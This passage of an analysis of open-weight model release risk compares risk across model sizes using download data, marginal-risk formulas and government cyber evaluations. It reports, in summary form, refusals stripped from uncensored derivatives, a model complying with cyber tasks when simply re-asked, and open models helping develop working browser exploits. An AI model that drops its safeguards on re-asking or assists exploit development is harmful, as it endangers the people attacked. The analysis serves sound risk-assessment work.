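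But the experiment is better evidence of interest in uncensored models than of harm from them. Of about 56,000 requests to run a model, only 19 contained toxic prompts, such as a request for instructions to make an illegal drug. Most were simple tests, such as arithmetic questions. All 3,832 download requests, counting every kind of model, came from 45 internet addresses, so very few people may have made them. The decoys ran no real model and gave only simple or canned replies, so some visitors may have noticed and left before revealing what they wanted.

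Published derivatives don't measure misuse either. An uncensored 8B model with 100,000 downloads is available to anyone who wants to misuse it, but the download count doesn't show how many people do so.

### Tests for severe harms

A few successful misuses in biology or cybersecurity could be catastrophic, so developers can't wait for recorded cases before assessing the risk. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in both fields, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

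The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models at that level. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

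OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company made the fine-tuned versions from the 120B model, the larger of the two, and that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. This is an argument from marginal risk, but a series of marginal steps can add up to a large increase in the capabilities anyone can download.

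If gpt-oss-120b stays below a capability threshold even after determined fine-tuning, the weaker gpt-oss-20b very probably does too. A safe result for a 20B model would be weak evidence about one six times its size, so it makes sense to test the larger model first for harms that depend on rare expertise. This reasoning doesn't apply to deepfakes or hate speech, where a small model is already capable enough and the number of copies matters more.

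The result is also specific to a model from August 2025. OpenAI used its own advanced training methods, which few attackers could have matched then, but such methods improve and spread. The best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, cited by Michigan Public. In May 2026, Michigan Public described closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as starting to get good at writing code to exploit the software flaws they found. If the gap stays below a year, open models will have similar abilities by spring 2027, and the first models to have them will probably be flagships.

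## What usage figures imply for release risk

A widely copied 8B model could pose more risk than a rarely copied flagship model, or far less, depending on what people can do with each copy.

### Risk as a sum over sizes

One way to write the risk that a family of open models adds is:

added risk = Σ (N × m × h) − B

The sum runs over the sizes in the family. For each size, N is the number of copies in use, m is the chance that someone misuses a given copy within, say, a year, and h is the average harm per misuse. B is the harm that the same people would have caused without the release, using older models, closed models or other tools.

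Suppose a million people run an 8B model, and one in 10,000 uses it for a fraud that costs the victim $10,000. That makes 100 frauds and $1 million of harm. The largest model in the same family has only 10,000 copies, but one in 1,000 belongs to a criminal who does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $5 million. If the fraudsters could have done 60% of their harm with older models, the 8B model added $400,000 of harm. If the larger model's criminals could have done half of theirs anyway, that model added $2.5 million. These numbers are invented, and if the 8B model's misuse rate were ten times higher, it would add more harm than the larger model.

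Usage data are mostly useful for estimating N, and only roughly. They also help estimate B, because if people already have tens of millions of copies of similar 8-billion-parameter models, most of those who would misuse a new one have a substitute. Counts of uncensored derivatives are some evidence about m, but nobody seems to have measured it for any size. Usage data can't be used to estimate h, which depends on what the model can do and how well its victims can defend themselves.

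### How much more harmful a large model would have to be

If every copy carried the same expected harm, models over 100B would account for 8.4% of the total harm, which is their share of downloads in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists. If they make up a share *s* of copies, and the expected harm of each copy (m × h) is *k* times that of a smaller model's copy, their share of the total harm, before subtracting B, is *sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*). This reaches one half when *k* = (1 − *s*) / *s*. With *s* at 8.4%, *k* is 0.916 / 0.084, so models over 100B would account for half the harm if each copy's expected harm were about 11 times that of a smaller model's copy.

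The break-even value depends heavily on how one measures use:

| Measure of use | Share of models over 100B | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the whole hub | 1% | 99 |
| Language-model downloads, sorted by active size | 1.5% | 66 |
| Language-model downloads, sorted by total size | 8.4% | 11 |
| Tokens of leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | at least 58% | at most 0.7 |

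The value of 99 is the least useful because most downloads across the whole hub are of encoders, which have little bearing on these harms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capabilities and risks for a single assessment to suit them all.

The token figure probably overstates the risk from large models, because hosts can block abuse, so misuse per token is likely to be lower on their services than on private machines. Download counts understate that risk because they count a hosting company's copy the same as a student's, even though the company's copy can serve many more people. If 1% of a flagship's copies served 1,000 people each and the rest served one person each, the average copy would serve about 11 people. That alone would bring the flagship to break-even, even if its users were no more dangerous than anyone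 else.

Whether *k* is above 11 depends on the harm. It may be close to 1 for hate speech, since a chatbot with 410 million parameters produced plenty of it. It could be in the thousands for writing a working attack on a modern web browser, because most small models would fail nearly every time.

### When one actor is enough

The sum suits harms that build up with each misuse, such as fraud and deepfakes. A single successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the number of attempts. If *n* groups try and each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

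1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of *n* groups independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten groups, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

The number of downloads does not appear in this formula. Suppose 100 groups want to carry out such an attack. Once a model is public, all of them can get it, so *n* is 100 whether 50,000 or 50 million other people have downloaded it. The model's ability matters far more. If a small model gives each group a 0.01% chance of success and a flagship gives each a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1% with the small model and 63% with the flagship.

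Hardware requirements could reduce *n* for a flagship. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced groups. If only 20 of the 100 groups could run the flagship, the chance would drop to 18%, still about 18 times the small model's.

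Groups without the hardware to run a model can pay a host to run it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them try to break into simulated company networks step by step. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, one attempt using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with Zhipu's flagship GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The models' own safeguards did little to stop the testers. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's other cyber tasks but complied when asked again. However, a host could notice such use and stop it.

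Popularity may still affect *n* a little. A popular model attracts more people who remove its refusals and publish the result, so groups with less skill can take part. A popular model is also harder to withdraw. A model with five downloads might disappear once it is removed from a hub, but one with 5,000 almost certainly won't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that removal deters many casual offenders but not motivated ones.

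The formula overstates the danger if all the groups would fail for the same reason. For example, if all 100 groups lack laboratory skills that no model can replace, their failures are not independent, and adding more such groups does not raise the risk. Nobody knows *p* or *n* for a real model, so the formula is better for comparing releases than for forecasting attacks.

### The case for testing popular small models

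Some might conclude from the download figures that more widely used models pose more risk, so popular small models need their own tests even if the flagship does well. This is most convincing for harms that don't require a very capable model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned model can depict a specific person and takes much less skill to use. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the researchers thought it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading.

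Shared flaws are another reason to test popular models. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open base models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them, and a fix reaches each application only if its developer chooses to install it. An 8B model can have a flaw that the flagship lacks, such as an unusual vulnerability to instructions hidden in a web page. If the 8B model has 60 million downloads and the flagship has four million, testing only the flagship would miss a flaw in the far more widely downloaded model. Kapoor and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic, because people customize open models in different ways, which could make their failures less uniform.

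Neither group concludes that scrutiny should rise with downloads in general, and it is hard to find anyone who defends that rule for every kind of harm. The rule would oddly direct the most scrutiny at a 23-million-parameter encoder, because that is the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. Testing a small model before release also does little to prevent deepfakes. The base model only has to be good at drawing people, as its developer intended, and someone else later adds a particular person's likeness with an adapter. Kapoor and colleagues think a crackdown on the specially tailored models is feasible even though containing the base models is not. The spread of small models is therefore a better argument for looking for shared flaws and monitoring derivatives than for withholding the models.

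### The case for concentrating on flagships

Tse and colleagues argue that most safety effort should go to the most capable models. Their framework, which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI (also called Zhipu), covers only open models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk. For models well below the frontier, it recommends simpler evaluations and self-governance, to avoid burdening the many developers whose models pose little danger. It also cites evidence that the "safety gap", the difference in a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards, grows with model size. If so, removing the refusals from a flagship model releases more dangerous ability than removing them from an 8B model.

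Government testers choose models in much the same way. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because they were candidates to lead open models in cyber capability. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2, and The Decoder reports that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting.

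There is now evidence that a flagship model can substantially help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to analyze such fixes for the Firefox browser, and it produced working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A single capable group could produce such attacks and use them on anyone who hasn't yet received the update, regardless of how many times GLM-5.3 has been downloaded.

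Concentrating on the frontier is a problem because the frontier moves. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a year or two, a new model with the same abilities will probably be well below the frontier and qualify for lighter treatment, but it will be just as useful to an attacker unless defenses have improved. Tse and colleagues partly address this by keeping fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, taking account of how well society can withstand an attack, and advising developers to review their thresholds as capabilities accumulate. A rule that only compares each model with its strongest rival, like the lowest tier of DeepSeek's policy, has none of these safeguards.

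### The case for counting only added risk

On the third view, only marginal risk counts, so one more small model may add very little. Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in 2024, though *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that several of the same researchers had already recommended it in a policy brief. Their method has six steps, which might go as follows for a new 4B model and phishing emails:

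1. Identify the threat: individual scammers who want convincing emails.
2. Assess the existing risk: the scammers can already use older 4B models, closed chatbots or their own writing.
3. Assess the existing defenses: email providers filter out suspicious messages, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: compare the new model's emails with those of the older models.
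5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, for instance by updating the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the filters work equally well in every language.

If phishing emails written with an open model are no better than those written without it, releasing the model adds almost no risk, even if ten million people download it. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps for assessing risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete and did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk.

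The baseline set by existing open models can be high in absolute terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did comparably well. Releasing gpt-oss-120b therefore added little to the baseline, but with the baseline this high, that is not very reassuring about the overall risk.

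The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one possible approach but warns that small increases can add up. If 20 releases each raised the total risk by 5%, each might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.7. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. The effect of a release is hard to estimate because it depends on what people later do with the model.

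Baselines also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They also said that the analysis would have to change as models improved. Epoch's Firefox experiment makes their assumption look less safe, because an attacker with an open model could act before most users have the fix, although the experiment involved a slightly different task and wasn't a case of misuse.

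The biggest difficulty in assessing the risk of small models is deciding whose alternatives to count. A 27B model can add risk even when a much stronger flagship is already public, because someone with one gaming graphics card can't run the flagship at home. For that person, the 27B model replaces either a weaker local model or a hosted one whose owner can see the requests. Its marginal risk is what criminals gain from having that much ability and privacy together. That gain could be small, but comparing the model's test scores with the flagship's wouldn't measure it.

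### How soon small models catch up

The disagreement between these positions matters less if small models soon match the abilities of flagship models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were six to 12 months behind the best models of any kind, open or closed. This appears to be its latest estimate for consumer hardware.

Epoch's researchers worked out the largest model that would fit on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at four bits per parameter and with room for 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was about 40 billion parameters, and about 28 billion for the older RTX 4090. They then measured how far the best models under these limits lagged behind the best scores of any model. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index from Artificial Analysis, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge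 and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences.

The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Long conversations lower the size limit, but people who accept slower or less accurate answers can run models above it.

Newer scores fit the estimate reasonably well. In May 2026 Epoch AI published results on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A 35B Qwen3.5 model from February 2026 scored 144.9, while OpenAI's closed o3 had scored 147.3 by April 2025, so the open model lagged by at least ten months. The 35B model was within a point of Alibaba's own 235B model from July 2025 and four points above gpt-oss-120b. The margins of error are several points wide, so these comparisons are approximate.

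A 35B model is still medium-sized. Epoch's 2025 data include a small one, an 8B Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. In May 2025 it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60% eight months earlier. On a broader knowledge test, the 8B model matched a year-old version of GPT-4o. This is only one model, and science questions are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities.

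Open flagships follow the closed frontier more closely than models that run at home do. Epoch found that they lagged by an average of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capability in October. AISI's estimate for cyber was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A dangerous ability might therefore appear first in a closed model, about half a year later in an open flagship, and some months after that in a model that runs at home.

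When an ability first seen in models over 100B reaches models of 10B to 50B, the number of copies that have it doesn't grow much, because these models have only about 1.4 times as many downloads. The more important change for risk is that people can use the ability privately on a single graphics card. When it reaches models under 10B, the potential number of copies is about nine times that for models over 100B. The increase would be gradual, because existing copies of older small models don't improve and people have to download new ones.

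As small models improve, *k* in the break-even calculation falls. If flagships are 100 times as harmful per copy as small models for some type of attack, they account for 90% of the harm. If the ratio drops to 5, their share falls to 31%, though the harm they do may not have fallen, because the small models have become more harmful. AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities spread without safeguards. How much risk the small models eventually add depends on how well defenders use those months.

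A short lag also weakens the case for releasing some flagships. Suppose a developer decides that a 2-trillion-parameter model is safe to publish partly because few criminals could afford to run it. That reason no longer holds once a 30B model has the same ability, which may happen within a year. If the developer then approves the 30B model because a stronger one is already public, it is relying on an earlier approval that partly depended on few criminals being able to afford to run the model.

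### Testing two sizes instead of one

A developer could test both its largest variant and the one it expects people to copy most. It can't know in advance which one people will copy most, but the previous generation's usage is a good guide. For Qwen3, that would point to the 8B model, since automated tests may explain much of the 0.6B model's lead in downloads.

If the flagship passes its tests for help with biological weapons, repeating them on the weaker 8B model would waste money. Tests of the 8B model should instead cover harms it is capable enough to assist, such as fraud and harassment, and flaws that could affect many applications. They should also cover the forms of the model that people use, including a four-bit version and a few versions fine-tuned on harmless data, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

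Computing power for the extra tests would be fairly cheap. Ten of AISI's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 at advertised prices, and the same attacks with an 8B model should cost less. Staff time is probably the larger expense. Tse and colleagues want developers to try fine-tuning, merging, quantization and other changes before release, and to test again whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. Doing this for seven sizes could delay a release by weeks and would be hardest on small developers. Testing only two sizes is a compromise that could miss a problem in the other five.

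Removing dangerous material from the training data could protect every size of model in a family, if they are all trained on the same data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this filtering was ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training. But filtering may also remove useful knowledge, for example in biology, and it doesn't help if a user supplies the missing information in a prompt.

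### Watching derivatives after release

Developers can't see private use, so Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring the derivatives that people publish. Qwen alone gains about 200 derivatives a day, or 73,000 a year, and even a one-hour check of each would take around 40 full-time staff. Because downloads are highly concentrated, it would be more practical to check the most popular derivatives and the few accounts that publish most of the widely used conversions. Software can help identify an unlabeled derivative's base model, though a determined uploader can defeat it.

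A developer that finds a dangerous derivative can ask the hub to take it down. This helps most with harms that build up with each misuse, because it keeps the derivative away from casual users. It does much less to stop a single capable group, which may already have a copy. Removal also harms legitimate users, including security researchers who need models that don't refuse. Hubs would need a way to tell legitimate use from misuse, and the same derivative often serves both.

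For the flagship, time before release is more valuable than monitoring afterward. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access through its hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch's Firefox result shows that the published model could still carry out serious attacks, so a staged release may give defenders time without making the model harmless. Staging the release also delays access for people who can't use a hosted service, such as hospitals that must keep their data on site, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime.

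### Publishing better counts

Hubs could make release decisions easier by publishing deduplicated download counts by model size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads to illustrate how far an irreversible release can spread, but readers can't tell from a public counter how many users those downloads represent. Hugging Face has the necessary records, since Longpre and colleagues worked from them.

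A useful table would separate encoders from generative language models and list each conversion and adapter under the size of its base model. Monthly totals for each size would reveal little about individual users. The table would probably take little work to produce, but Hugging Face sells detailed download data to publishers and might not want to publish a version for free. If regulators or developers began to use the counts to decide which models to test, some publishers would have a reason to split a popular model across several pages to keep its count low. Hugging Face could limit this by adding up downloads by base model.
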